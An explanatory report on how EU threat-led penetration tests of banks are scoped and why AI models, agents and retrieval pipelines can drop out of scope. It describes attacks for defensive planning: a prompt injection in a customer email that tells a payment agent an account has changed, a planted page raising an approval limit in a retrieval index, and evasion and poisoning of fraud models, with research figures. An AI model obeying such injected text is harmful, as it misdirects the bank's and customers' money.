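# Scoping threat-led penetration tests to include AI models, agents and retrieval pipelines

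## How a threat-led penetration test gets its scope

A threat-led penetration test (TLPT) is an attack exercise against a financial institution's live systems. Professional testers spend at least twelve weeks trying to reach agreed objectives in the systems behind the institution's most important business. They work from intelligence about attackers who might target that institution, and its security staff do not know that the attack is an exercise. In the European Union (EU), these tests are compulsory for the largest banks and insurers and for much of the financial market infrastructure.

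Two EU laws govern threat-led penetration tests (TLPTs). The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, available on EUR-Lex, creates the duty to test. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), or the TLPT regulation, sets out the procedure. Both build on an older voluntary method. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, has run intelligence-led attack tests since 2016 (DNB, 2025), and the European Central Bank (ECB) published a European framework for them, TIBER-EU, in May 2018. The current edition is the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). For banks it supervises, the ECB also publishes the *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, which explains that DORA and the TLPT regulation are binding, while TIBER-EU is detailed advice on how to comply with them.

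### The test and the people in it

DORA also requires ordinary testing at least once a year. Every financial entity except the very smallest must run appropriate tests on all the ICT (information and communication technology) systems and applications that support its critical or important functions. Article 25 lists many kinds of test, from vulnerability scans and source code reviews to conventional penetration tests. The European Commission explains in recital 12 of the TLPT regulation that a conventional penetration test gives useful detail about technical and configuration weaknesses, often in a single system. It does not follow a targeted attack through the whole organisation, including its staff, procedures and machines.

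A conventional penetration tester assigned to a bank's payment application will report flaws in that application. TLPT testers at the same bank might start with a deceptive email to someone in the accounts department, take over a laptop, find an administrator's password on a shared drive and only then reach the payment application, while the bank's defenders try to catch them throughout. The brief for a TLPT also names a business function rather than a system, so the bank has to work out which systems that function relies on, and any system it misses gets no objective.

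Only a few people are allowed to know about the test. A control team manages it, made up of a few of the entity's staff and sometimes staff of its suppliers. Its lead needs direct access to senior management. The defenders, or blue team, are told only after the test ends, unless something goes wrong. An outside threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the entity and how, and the testers, or red team, carry out the attack. The TLPT authority assigns a test manager and at least one alternate, who follow every phase. The control team needs their agreement at several points. The ECB is the TLPT authority for the banks it classes as significant, though it may delegate day-to-day oversight of a test to a national team. Those banks must hire external testers. Other entities may use their own staff if the authority approves, but they must hire external testers every three tests.

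The hiring rules are strict because the targets are live systems. In Article 7, the European Commission asks for an external red team with a manager with at least five years' experience, at least two further testers with two years each, and five earlier assignments among them. The list of required knowledge includes reconnaissance, exploit development, physical break-ins and social engineering, but not machine learning. The list is open-ended, so a control team can ask for that expertise on its own initiative.

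Size decides most of the question of who must undergo a test. Article 2 of the TLPT regulation covers:

- banks of global or other systemic importance, and parts of such banks;
- central securities depositories and central counterparties;
- payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the two preceding years;
- electronic money institutions above the same line, or with more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding;
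- trading venues with the highest turnover in their country or more than 5 per cent of the EU's, in any of several classes of instrument;
- the largest insurers, after a two-stage filter that ends with premiums above €3 billion, technical provisions above €30 billion, or more than a tenth of the assets of their country's insurance sector.

An authority can exempt an entity on this list from testing if its impact, its bearing on financial stability or its ICT risk profile does not justify a test. It can also require other kinds of entity to test after a similar assessment. Entities normally test every three years, but the authority may shorten or lengthen that interval. In the Netherlands, according to DNB's *Threat Led Penetration Testing (TLPT)*, the central bank identifies the institutions and then formally instructs them to carry out the test.

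### From function to flag

Article 26(2) of DORA requires each test to cover several or all of an entity's critical or important functions, on the live production systems that support them. The entity must identify "all relevant underlying ICT systems, processes and technologies" for those functions, including anything it has outsourced, and then assess which functions the test needs to cover. That assessment determines the scope, and the competent authorities validate it.

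Under the TLPT regulation, the entity has three months from the authority's notification to submit a project charter, the contact details of its control team lead and a code name for the test. Within six months of the notification, it must submit the scope specification document, whose required contents are listed in Annex II. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) provides voluntary templates based on that annex, but any format is acceptable if the content is complete. Some authorities have their own formats. The Dutch one, DNB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (2026), reached version 2.1 in June 2026 and covers both TIBER tests and TLPTs.

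The document opens with a list of all the critical or important functions the entity has identified, including those it does not want tested. Under DORA, a function is critical or important if its disruption would materially harm the entity's financial performance or the soundness or continuity of its services, or if its failure would materially impair the entity's compliance with its licence and with financial services law. Many entities can start from the business impact analysis they have already done for continuity planning. The ECB advises control teams to describe functions at a fairly high level and merge narrow ones, and suggests a maximum of ten per entity. A typical entry is as broad as "interbank payments", so nearly all the technical detail has to come from the later steps.

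The entity must then justify including or excluding each function. The regulation has seven criteria: the function's importance to the financial sector and to stability, its importance to daily business, how easily another provider could replace it, its links to other functions, its location, how far other entities depend on it, and any threat intelligence about it. In a recital, the European Commission adds that a function's symbolic or political status can count. Large groups will usually leave some functions out, since a single test of everything might be unworkable, but they must explain each omission. The framework also lets an entity add non-critical components, such as backup or pre-production systems, as long as they do not interfere with testing the critical functions.

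For each function that stays in scope, the control team identifies the systems that support it. The ECB's templates divide the function into subfunctions and list the supporting systems and services under each, with a justification. Subfunctions are the ECB's addition. Annex II goes straight from the function to "the identified ICT system(s) supporting that critical or important function". That wording is also narrower than Article 26(2) of DORA, which requires processes and technologies to be identified too. A control team could therefore satisfy Annex II with a list of applications and still fall short of Article 26(2), depending on how one reads "relevant" and "underlying" in that article. No published ruling or guidance among the EU texts discussed here settles how detailed the identification has to be. One system can support several subfunctions. In the ECB's blank template, "System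 2" appears under three subfunctions across two functions, with a separate row each time because its compromise would do different damage in each place.

Every system row also records whether an outside company runs the system, which company that is, and in which jurisdictions the entity uses it. These entries matter early on because an outside provider may have to join the test, and authorities in other member states may want to take part or observe. The ECB recommends that contracts with ICT suppliers permit testing on the supplier's infrastructure, which is hard to arrange if the document doesn't name the supplier.

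The final step is to set the flags, which are objectives in supporting systems that the testers try to reach. Under the TIBER-EU framework, each system in scope needs at least one. The control team assigns each flag to a kind of harm: a breach of confidentiality, a loss of integrity or a loss of availability. Annex II has a fourth option, authenticity, which the ECB's scoping template lacks. The team also describes what would count as success, to prevent later disputes about whether the testers reached the flag. The flags are preliminary at this stage, and the control team and the test manager can revise them once the intelligence arrives and again during the attack.

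The ECB illustrates this with interbank payments, an example with two subfunctions and four supporting systems. Two of the systems belong to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages.

| Subfunction | Supporting system | Outside provider | Sample flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment services to major financial institutions | SWIFT network infrastructure | SWIFT | Availability: disrupt the bank's internal SWIFT infrastructure so that transactions stall |
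| Payment services to major financial institutions | SWIFT gateway and web access | SWIFT | Integrity: steal funds by changing the accounts that receive them |
| Clearing house operations | Clearing system A | None | None given |
| Clearing house operations | Clearing system B | None | None given |

The justifications are mostly economic. Large institutions need interbank payments to stay liquid, and clearing houses reduce the risk that one side of a trade fails to settle. The ECB adds that the gateway controls and authenticates access to the network. Each of the four entries identifies only a system or service, so a reader cannot tell what software is inside "Clearing system A" or what feeds it. That level of detail is reasonable for a one-page illustration, but it doesn't show how banks fill in the form, and completed scope documents are confidential.

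The integrity flag describes a business outcome, money in the wrong account, but is attached to one system, the gateway. An attacker could change the account number earlier, in whatever software prepares the payment instruction. The gateway would then transmit a valid message and the bank would lose the same money, although nobody had attacked the flagged system. A thorough control team would give the preparing software its own row, but to do so it must know that the software exists and can alter the account number.

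### What the scope document governs afterwards

Before the test, the entity's management body, usually the board in a bank, must approve the scope document. The TLPT authority then approves it if it is complete and allows "an appropriate and effective TLPT". According to the responsibility table in the ECB's guide, at a significant bank the control team lead writes the document, the management body is accountable for it, and the test manager approves it after consulting the bank's day-to-day supervisors. Several people could notice a gap, but how likely they are to do so depends on what they already know about the bank's technology, because the document shows only the systems the control team found.

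After the threat intelligence provider is contracted, the control team gives it the approved scope. Article 10 governs the next stage, which the ECB expects to take four to six weeks. The provider looks for attackers with a motive to target the entity and for weaknesses visible from outside, such as leaked passwords, look-alike web domains, vulnerable software and careless posts by employees. It is supposed to do this system by system. Because outsiders can learn little about a bank's internal systems, the ECB wants the bank to supply a business and technical overview of each supporting system in scope. The overview need not include a component that is missing from the scope document, so the provider may never learn of it.

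From this research the provider proposes attack scenarios, which together must target every function in scope. The control team lead picks at least three after consulting the provider, the test managers and the testers, who judge whether the scenarios are feasible. The threat intelligence report must contain one scenario with a loss of availability, one with corrupted data and one with a breach of confidentiality. One of the selected scenarios may be forward-looking and need not be based on observed threats. According to the ECB's scope guidance, the final choice of scenarios can leave some of the functions in scope untested.

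Under Article 11, the testers use the scope document and the intelligence report to write a red team test plan. For each scenario, the plan sets out the attacker they will imitate, the target functions and supporting systems, the flags, and the route they expect to take. It also lists forbidden techniques and sets out leg-ups, meaning information or access that the control team can give the testers when they get stuck and have no reasonable alternative. Both the control team and the authority must approve the plan. Active testing then lasts at least twelve weeks, with progress reports at least weekly. The testers have to get into the entity's systems, move through them, act on their objectives and get out again.

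The ECB lets testers use any part of the entity's ICT infrastructure, including systems outside the scope document, as an entry point or stepping stone towards the systems that support a critical function, since a real attacker would do the same. The European Commission, however, forbids the "unauthorised inclusion of out-of-scope systems". The most natural way to reconcile the two is through the test plan, since the control team and the authority can authorise a route across an unlisted system when they approve the attack path. Testers may therefore happen to pass through an unlisted AI system on their way elsewhere, but they will have no objective there and perhaps no intelligence about it, and the plan will allot it no time.

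The control team lead and the test managers can still correct a gap in the scope after testing has begun, because Article 11(6) allows them to approve changes to the plan, including its scope, target systems and flags. If the testers find an assistant that can release payments, for example, the control team can add it. How often this happens is not public. Twelve weeks is little time to prepare an attack on an unfamiliar system, and the control team would also have to redo part of its risk assessment during the test.

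The scope reappears in the closing reports under Article 12. Within four weeks of the end of active testing, the testers report which flags they did and did not reach. By week ten, the blue team must report what it detected, and both sides must have replayed the attack together. They then hold a joint exercise on the weaknesses found and, where relevant, on matters the test could not reach. A summary for the authority includes the validated scope, with the reasons for including or excluding functions and the systems, processes and technologies behind them. The authority's attestation, which other authorities rely on for mutual recognition, must name the functions in scope and the outside ICT providers that took part, but Annex VIII does not require it to list the supporting systems. An attestation can therefore show that a bank has tested its interbank payments without showing which systems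 the test covered.

### A model, an agent and a retrieval pipeline

Neither Annex II nor the ECB's scope guidance uses the words "artificial intelligence", and neither excludes AI. A hypothetical bank's handling of missing payments shows what a control team might be looking for. A small firm writes to the bank that a supplier has not received the €40,000 the firm sent on Monday. A clerk used to read such emails, look up the payment, check the procedure manual, and then either ask the receiving bank to trace the money or correct a mistake and send it again. Software now does most of this work.

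Part of that software is a model, a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training to fit a large body of data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Some models produce a score, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. The one on the enquiries desk is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. It reads the firm's email and returns a label ("missing payment, urgent"), a summary and a draft reply. It can do nothing else on its own, but if it wrongly labels the email as a request to cancel the payment, the case goes to the wrong queue even though every other system in the bank is working as designed.

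An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are operations in other systems that the agent can call. The bank's agent can look up the payment, compare the account number with the supplier's invoice, send a trace request and, within limits, issue the payment again. The model runs inside an orchestration layer, which is mostly conventional code. This layer assembles the model's input, calls the tools the model selects, keeps a memory of the case and passes each step's result to the next. To act in the payment system, the agent needs a service identity, which is an account or token with permissions attached. Those permissions limit what the agent can do with the firm's money, whatever the model chooses.

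The model's training data did not include the bank's current procedures, such as today's cut-off times or the amount above which a second employee must approve a repeated payment, so a retrieval pipeline supplies them. It collects the manual and the latest circulars, cuts them into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The bank stores these lists in a vector index, a database searchable by similarity of meaning. When the firm's email arrives, the pipeline converts it in the same way, finds the closest passages and places them in the model's input beside the email. Suppose the real approval limit is €25,000 and somebody has slipped a page into the collection that gives it as €250,000. If the payment system does not enforce the limit itself, the agent may now send the €40,000 again without a second signature, even though nobody has changed the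 model, the agent's code or the payment system.

For a TLPT, the weights, the orchestration code, the service identity, the document collection and the vector index are all AI components, because a control team could name each one as an element of scope. The bank's application inventory may list them all as a single entry, "payment enquiries".

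## Where AI components drop out of the breakdown

If the control team copies "payment enquiries" from the inventory into the scope document, the entry covers a model, an agent and a retrieval pipeline without mentioning any of them. Other AI components may not be covered by the scope document at all. The published rules and templates show several places where a component can be left out, but what control teams do at those places has to be inferred.

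### How finely to divide a system

Article 1 of the TLPT regulation defines eighteen terms, but "ICT system" is not one of them. The hypothetical bank could list its enquiries desk in one row, or give separate rows to the case-handling application, the agent, the model and the vector index. Either version would satisfy Annex II. The AI components drop out when the control team breaks subfunctions down into systems and decides what counts as one item, because the easiest decision is to keep the inventory's existing divisions.

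The Dutch format of June 2026 may encourage this. DNB asks for wording "accessible to senior management", and prefers that the document leave out names and detailed technical information "that can reveal the identity of the entity". The second request is a confidentiality rule, with the same purpose as the test's code name, but a hurried reader could take the two together as an instruction to leave technology out. The description "language model that sorts payment enquiries" does not identify the bank, and a board member will understand it at least as well as "enquiries platform". A product name that the bank has advertised to its customers would identify it, so the control team would have to replace the name with a description like that one.

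DNB also refers to "key systems and services" in some places and "all systems and services that are used to support" the functions in another. A control team that works from "key" has a reason to leave out whatever it considers secondary. It might leave out an index of the procedure manual, for example, even though the index becomes important if somebody changes the approval limit in it.

Broad rows are reasonable because they keep the scope document short enough to be useful to the board that has to approve it. Every application contains databases, message queues and software libraries, and nobody expects a row for each, which could mean several hundred entries. A broad row still leaves the agent in scope, but testers have to discover it themselves, and whether they attack it depends on the wording of the flag and their own curiosity. If the flag on "payment enquiries" is to have a payment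 sent again to the wrong account, competent testers may well find the agent and attack it. But they could steal customer records from the case database without touching the agent, if that were the flag instead.

### Models that arrive through a supplier

When a bank uses a hosted language model, its software sends text over the internet to a provider, which runs the model and sends text back. The bank's records list the provider as a contract, but its application inventory lists only the software that makes the calls. A control team that starts from the inventory will therefore miss the model.

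Annex II requires the names of suppliers, but only as a detail of a system already on the list. The bank's own developers wrote the orchestration layer for the enquiries desk, and the bank runs it on its own servers, so the bank can defensibly enter the desk as not outsourced. The model provider's name then never appears in the document. The ECB asks a better question in its template: whether an outside company supports the system. The provider of a hosted model plainly does. The Dutch tables have no column for providers, so a control team that uses them for a TLPT must add the providers itself.

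Comparing the scope document with the project charter, which the entity submits earlier, is a quick way to find dropped components. Under Annex I, the charter lists the critical or important functions that outside ICT providers support and names the provider for each. If it names a model provider for payments but the scope document includes no system through which that provider supports payments, the scope document is missing a component. This check works only if whoever compiled the charter counted the model provider as an ICT provider for that function.

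A model can be even harder to find in purchased software. Suppose the bank buys its case-handling product, and in a routine update the vendor later adds a feature that summarises each case and suggests what to do next, using a model that another company hosts. The inventory still lists the product under its original name, so the model is missing from it before scoping begins. Even a control team trying to list every model would have to ask the vendor. Annex II does not help either, because it requires the name of the bank's provider, which is the vendor, and has no field for the vendor's own suppliers.

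A control team may also leave out a hosted model it knows about because it considers the model the supplier's responsibility. In a guide to scoping AI penetration tests published by the Cloud Security Alliance, a testing firm asks clients whether they use an API from an established provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and notes that these providers do security work themselves. The provider protects the weights and the servers they run on, but the bank still decides which emails reach the model, which documents accompany them and what the agent may do with the answer. In the earlier example, the false limit of €250,000 entered through the bank's own document collection.

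### Platforms that belong to no function

A bank may have a central team build one AI platform, with a gateway to several models, a common vector index and a store of approved instructions, rather than let each department connect to models separately. The enquiries desk, fraud analysts, lawyers and programmers all use it. To break down a critical function, the control team would naturally ask the function's owner what it relies on. The head of payments, for example, names the payment systems. The platform team owns no critical function, so nobody asks it, and the platform isn't listed under any of the functions that depend on it.

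The templates have room to list a shared system under each function that uses it, but no item in Annex II requires the control team to look for such systems. The nearest provision covers a function's links to other functions, but it is a criterion the entity uses to choose functions.

Secrecy makes the gap harder to close, because a control team member who asks the platform team which payment processes use its models may give the exercise away. CBEST, the British threat-led testing scheme, has a similar difficulty. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the group that manages a test usually includes one expert for each system under test. An AI specialist would therefore join once an AI system was in scope, and until then the group may have nobody who knows that the system should be included.

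A bank's login directory has the same problem, since every function uses it and none owns it. Testers attack it anyway because it is on the route to their targets. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), a summary of 13 tests, describes attackers who target domain credentials, meaning logins that work across a whole network, and then move from machine to machine with ordinary remote-access tools. Testers have less reason to attack an AI platform unless it has a flag.

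Groups of companies are a partial exception. When several banks in a group rely on the same internal IT company, the authorities can arrange a joint test, in which at least one scenario must include that company's underlying systems, processes and technologies. The same requirement applies to an outside supplier in a pooled test, in which several institutions test together. The European Commission sets no such requirement for a test of a single entity.

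### Tools that only advise

Suppose now that the bank's agent cannot send payments, only propose actions for a clerk to accept or reject. The bank classes the tool as decision support. Both the ECB and DNB want the control team to justify including each system by explaining how and why it supports the function. Here the clerk and the payment system seem to be a full explanation of how the function works, so the tool drops out at the justification step.

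Whether a tool is advisory depends on what the staff do with its advice. A clerk with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If checking a proposal means opening the payment record, the invoice and the manual, the clerk will probably accept many proposals on trust. To find out whether this is happening, a bank has to measure how many of the wrong proposals its clerks catch, for instance by putting known errors into the queue. The share of all proposals that clerks reject isn't enough, because it may be low only because the tool is usually right.

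Continuity planning can produce the same omission. A business impact analysis typically estimates how long the business could manage without a given system. The bank could manage without the advisory tool because the clerks would return to the manual, though they would work more slowly. But this estimate covers only the harm from an outage. If the tool keeps running and proposes the wrong account numbers, the bank may be worse off than if it had stopped.

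A control team that lists only what would stop the business if it failed is applying a narrower test than either DORA or DNB's June format supports. DORA's definition of a critical or important function also counts "defective" performance, which fits an enquiries desk that stays open but gets payments wrong. DNB's June format describes critical functions as the people, processes and technologies needed to deliver a core service, which could include the clerk's habit of clicking "accept".

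### Attack methods for servers, networks and staff

An AI component can also drop out after the control team has listed it, when the testers write their plan. In recital 21 of the TLPT regulation, the European Commission describes exploitation as the stage of an attack at which the testers try "to compromise the servers, networks of the financial entity" and to manipulate its staff through social engineering.

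An attack on the enquiries agent need not involve any of these. An attacker could email the bank about a missing payment and include a sentence telling the model that the supplier's account number has changed. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows an attacker's instructions. If it works, the attacker has only sent an email to an address set up to receive them, without breaking into any server or network or deceiving any employee.

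Recital 21 does not rule out such an attack. Recitals explain a law but create no duties, and the European Commission says that the techniques should include the listed stages "as appropriate". The practical difficulty is that Annex IV requires the test plan to list the techniques that testers may and may not use. A team accustomed to servers, networks and staff might leave prompt injection off both lists. The testers would then have to ask for approval during the test, or more likely would not think to ask.

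The recital is probably a weak explanation for the omissions, because tests in the UK show a similar pattern without it. The Bank of England groups its findings from the 13 tests under infrastructure and data, identity and access, detection and response, network security, and staff awareness. It counted 469 successful tactics, and those it describes include deceptive emails, passwords left on shared drives and malicious code that trusted programs load. None of its findings concerns an AI component as a target, though the summary covers only the most significant findings, so some of the tests may have involved one. Even so, testers' habits and training seem likely to matter more than the recital.

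### AI as the attacker's tool

Supervisors have written a lot about AI in 2026, but mostly about a different danger, the cyber threats that AI enables. On 7 July the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, published a formal warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). On the same day Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of significant banks, asking each bank for a plan of action by 31 October (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*).

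Both texts deal mainly with attackers who use AI. The European Systemic Risk Board warns that the most capable models can find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks within minutes or hours, where human experts took days or weeks. Banks may then need more urgent fixes than they can test before installing them. Buch therefore gives priority to faster patching, better monitoring and closer control of suppliers. The *Joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience*, which the UK's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury issued in May 2026, has the same emphasis. It describes current models as already more capable than a skilled practitioner, as well as faster and cheaper.

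A control team that reads these documents might add an attacker who uses AI to its scenarios and assume it has covered AI. The addition is sensible, but it doesn't bring the bank's own AI into scope. Testers who use a model to find a flaw in the bank's SWIFT gateway have tested only the gateway, and a fraudster can write the email that misleads the enquiries agent without using AI. A scope document can cover the attacker's AI or the bank's AI without covering both, so it has to list the bank's AI among the supporting systems and describe the attacker's use of AI in the threat scenario.

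The letter and the warning do touch on AI inside banks. In an annex, Buch says a bank's risk appetite framework should reflect its internal use of such models and its indirect exposure to them. She also calls accurate asset inventories a basic control and wants banks to identify third-party software and open-source components, but she does not mention TLPTs.

The European Systemic Risk Board says it is "challenging" for any financial institution to establish and maintain a view of where and how it uses AI, since AI is found in customer interfaces, internal agents, business processes and connections with third parties. This supports the suspicion that a control team may start from an incomplete inventory, but the board gives no figures and does not relate the remark to the scope of tests. It mentions TIBER and TLPT in a footnote, as examples of existing testing frameworks that authorities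 should consider when organising cooperation. It also intends to consider whether testing frameworks need to reflect the new developments.

### What the British and German authorities ask for

CBEST's scoping rules are similar to the EU's. The 2024 edition of the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires a scope document that lists "important business services", the key systems behind each service, and the "compromise actions" that testers will attempt, which correspond to the EU's flags. Its scoping section does not name AI or define how large a key system may be.

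In the UK, by contrast, the regulator drafts the first version of the scope and selects the services. The firm then proposes the systems and justifies its choices with an impact assessment. It therefore still supplies the technical detail, and AI components drop out at that level. An important business service is by definition one that the firm provides to somebody else, so a model used in a purely internal process, such as forecasting the bank's cash needs, can enter the scope only if a service to outsiders depends on it.

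Two other British rules affect how likely anyone is to notice a gap. Firms must remove system names and configuration details from reports before sending them to the regulator, which protects sensitive information but leaves the regulator less to compare with what it knows about the firm's technology. The Bank of England also makes testers responsible for reporting a firm they suspect of manipulating the scope "to exclude vulnerable or important systems". The TLPT regulation has no matching provision. The Bank's rule is aimed at dishonesty, so it would not cover a control team that omits the AI platform because its members don't know the platform exists.

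Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has gone into much more detail about AI, though in guidance on ICT risk in general. Its 38-page *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* ("guidance on ICT risks in the use of AI in financial companies", 2025) is not binding, according to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026). PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector* says entities must look for weaknesses in a model's training, in the data pipelines that feed it and in inference (running the trained model). QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk* reports that BaFin wants simulated attacks, including the corruption of training data, and penetration tests that look for weaknesses specific to AI.

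A German bank that follows this guidance ought to know much more about its models than a reader could learn from the entry "payment enquiries". Its control team would still have to include that knowledge in the scope document. BaFin puts its section on testing AI in the chapter on development, before the chapter on operation. A model can pass a laboratory test even if nobody has examined the emails, documents and permissions it works with in production.

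### Do technology-neutral rules already cover AI?

One could object that the missing words do not matter. Article 26(2) of DORA covers processes and technologies as well as systems. Neither Annex II nor the ECB's guidance names databases or firewalls, yet nobody supposes these are exempt, and a list of technologies would soon be out of date. BaFin's view supports the objection: according to the advisory firm Baker Tilly, it regards an AI system as a combination of ICT assets and ICT infrastructure. The firm concludes that institutions must bring models, prompts, vector databases and model providers into their existing ICT governance.

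The objection looks legally right, since a bank could hardly tell its authority that a payment agent is not an ICT system. But that legal status does not put the agent into the scope document, which largely determines what happens next. The ECB describes the document as "the boundaries of the test" and as the list of options from which the scenarios come.

The scope boundaries have legal weight because Article 7(1)(i) bans both the unauthorised inclusion of out-of-scope systems and the unauthorised destruction of equipment. Testers who find an unlisted AI platform therefore need permission before they attack it, and they earn no flag for reaching it.

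How much the prohibition matters depends on why the component is missing from the breakdown. An agent within the listed system "payment enquiries" is arguably already in scope. The central AI platform, which another department runs, is out of scope because no row lists it. A model inside a purchased product is harder to classify. The product is in scope, but the model runs on computers owned by a company that may never have agreed to a test, so cautious testers would ask before testing them.

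The regulation's later annexes return to the wider words "processes and technologies", but this does not repair the omission. Annex V requires the testers to report on the systems, processes and technologies that they targeted, but "as identified in the red team test plan". Annex IV only requires that plan to include the target functions and their supporting ICT systems. If the control team leaves a component out of the scope document, the component can therefore also be missing from the plan and the testers' report, even though each document contains everything its annex requires.

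Defenders of neutral rules can fairly reply that Article 11(6) allows changes to the scope during the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) adds an earlier check, in which the intelligence provider and the entity should re-validate the flags once they have selected the scenarios. Both provisions help a control team that learns of a component late. But re-validation starts from the flags in the scope document, and a component without a row there has no flag to re-validate. Someone has to discover it another way. A tester might notice the agent's service identity in a log, or an intelligence provider might find a software vendor advertising the bank as a customer for its AI product.

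### How often components go missing

The ECB, the European Systemic Risk Board and the Bank of England do not say in any of these documents how many AI components scope documents leave out. Outsiders cannot count them while the scope documents remain confidential. The Bank of England lists poor asset management among the underlying gaps that often lead to recurring vulnerabilities, but does not single out AI.

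*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92 per cent of the banks it supervises. That figure covers cyber and ICT weaknesses in general, so it doesn't show how many of the banks have complete AI inventories.

A proper estimate would need two lists from the same bank, one of the AI components that affect its critical functions and one of the systems in its scope document. The TLPT authorities already receive the scope documents. They could ask for the list of AI components when a test begins and publish the totals without naming any bank.

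## Models as separate targets

An attacker has compromised a server once they can run code on it, or read or change its data without permission. A host-level test checks servers, accounts and networks only for breaches of this kind. An attacker can get the output they want from a model without any such breach. Suppose a bank's fraud model scores each card payment between 0 and 1, and the bank declines anything above 0.5. A €900 electronics purchase on a stolen card would score 0.8, so the thief instead makes three €300 purchases in shops the cardholder often uses, and each scores 0.4. The bank loses €900 even though the server received valid payments, ran the right software and returned the scores that the model's weights produce.

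A tester can usually compare what ordinary software did with what it should have done. If a clerk's account releases a payment without the required approval, something has gone wrong. A fraud model has no comparable rule, because the bank expects it to miss some frauds. A single missed fraud looks the same on the server whether the thief was lucky or understood how the model behaves.

Predictive models often support critical functions more directly than language models do. The language model on the enquiries desk deals with payments that have already gone wrong, whereas a fraud score can stop a payment before it leaves the bank. Frauds are so rare that reviewing every transaction by hand would cost too much (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, *FraudBench*, 2026), so usually no employee is involved. Credit scores help determine who gets a loan. Money-laundering scores determine which transfers an investigator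 looks at, so a failure can put the bank in breach of financial services law, which is one of DORA's grounds for calling a function critical.

The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists seventeen types of attack on financial AI and notes that attackers often work through legitimate channels. An attacker can target the model itself by crafting its inputs, poisoning its training data, tampering with its file or using its answers to copy it. Prompt injection also works through a model's input, but it matters most when the model can act through an agent.

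### Inputs crafted to change a score

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. The attacker needs to be able to submit a payment or an application, as a customer can, and needs some way to learn which alterations help. That could be knowledge of the model, a copy of it, or many attempts.

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, trained a simple statistical model on a public set of 284,807 European card transactions from 2013, 492 of them fraudulent. The model caught 92 per cent of the frauds held back for testing. The researchers then used full knowledge of the model to alter the frauds it had caught, and the share it caught fell to 56 per cent. To protect cardholders, the published data replaces 28 of the 30 fields with abstract combinations of the original ones, and the researchers changed these freely. A thief can choose the amount of a purchase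 but cannot set an abstract field to a chosen value, so the experiment does not show whether a real thief could cause that drop.

For *FraudBench*, Zeng and colleagues attacked three kinds of model on four public datasets and checked whether each altered record could exist. An unrestricted attack might describe a card as partly Visa and partly Mastercard, which a payment system would reject. On simulated card payments, such an attack cut a neural network's score for ranking frauds above legitimate payments from 0.626 to 0.005, where 1 is perfect. None of the altered records that changed the model's classification was valid.

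The results on Lending Club loans were very different. When the researchers discarded invalid records after the attack, an average of 3.7 changed verdicts remained. They then let the attack alter only fields that a borrower can influence, and had it recalculate the monthly instalment at every step to match the loan's amount, interest rate and term. This produced 2,832 valid changed verdicts, roughly a tenth of the test loans based on the stated sample sizes. The count includes every changed verdict, so some may have reclassified a good borrower as a bad one.

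On a set of online payments, the restriction to fields the attacker can influence had the opposite effect, and valid changed verdicts fell from about 94 to 4. The model relied mostly on information the attacker could not influence. Before setting a flag on a score, a control team should find out which inputs an outsider can influence and how much the score depends on them.

These figures come from attacks that used the model's internal calculations. Zeng and colleagues also ran attacks that used only the model's outputs, but did not build the validity rules into them. The study therefore has no figure for the attacker most like a real fraudster, who sees only outputs and must submit valid records. Clipping extreme values as a defence gave no reliable benefit. Training the neural network on attacked examples raised its ranking score under attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loan data.

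Models that detect money laundering often examine the network of transfers between accounts. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on such models that redirects some transfers to other recipients. The attack was also designed to preserve the number of short loops, in which money returns to its starting account after two or three transfers, because a bank might monitor that number. It reduced detection much more than untargeted changes did. The paper presents its design as a worst case. The simulated attacker knew the model, the whole network and the correct labels, and could redirect anyone's transfers, whereas a real launderer controls only some accounts.

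A host-level test would detect nothing unusual in any of these attacks, since the records arrive through the normal channel and the software handles them correctly. The damage would appear later, in payments, lending or the bank's required reporting of suspicious transfers.

### Poisoned training data

When a bank regularly retrains its fraud model on recent payments, fraudsters gain some influence over what the model learns, even though they cannot edit the training set, because undetected fraud enters it labelled as legitimate.

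*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates an attacker who exploits this. The attacker controls some customers' online banking, perhaps through malware on their devices, and studies how those customers spend. The attacker then builds an imitation of the bank's fraud detector, tests candidate frauds on it and submits only those that pass. If the real detector also accepts them, it learns at the next retraining to treat such payments as normal for those customers, and the attacker can gradually raise the amounts.

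The researchers used two datasets of real, anonymised bank transactions and added artificial frauds. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, they took up to €1 million from thirty victims without being noticed. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the bank caught 55 to 91 per cent of attacks, but often only after they had run for weeks. Average thefts in those settings ranged from €41,995 to €388,342.

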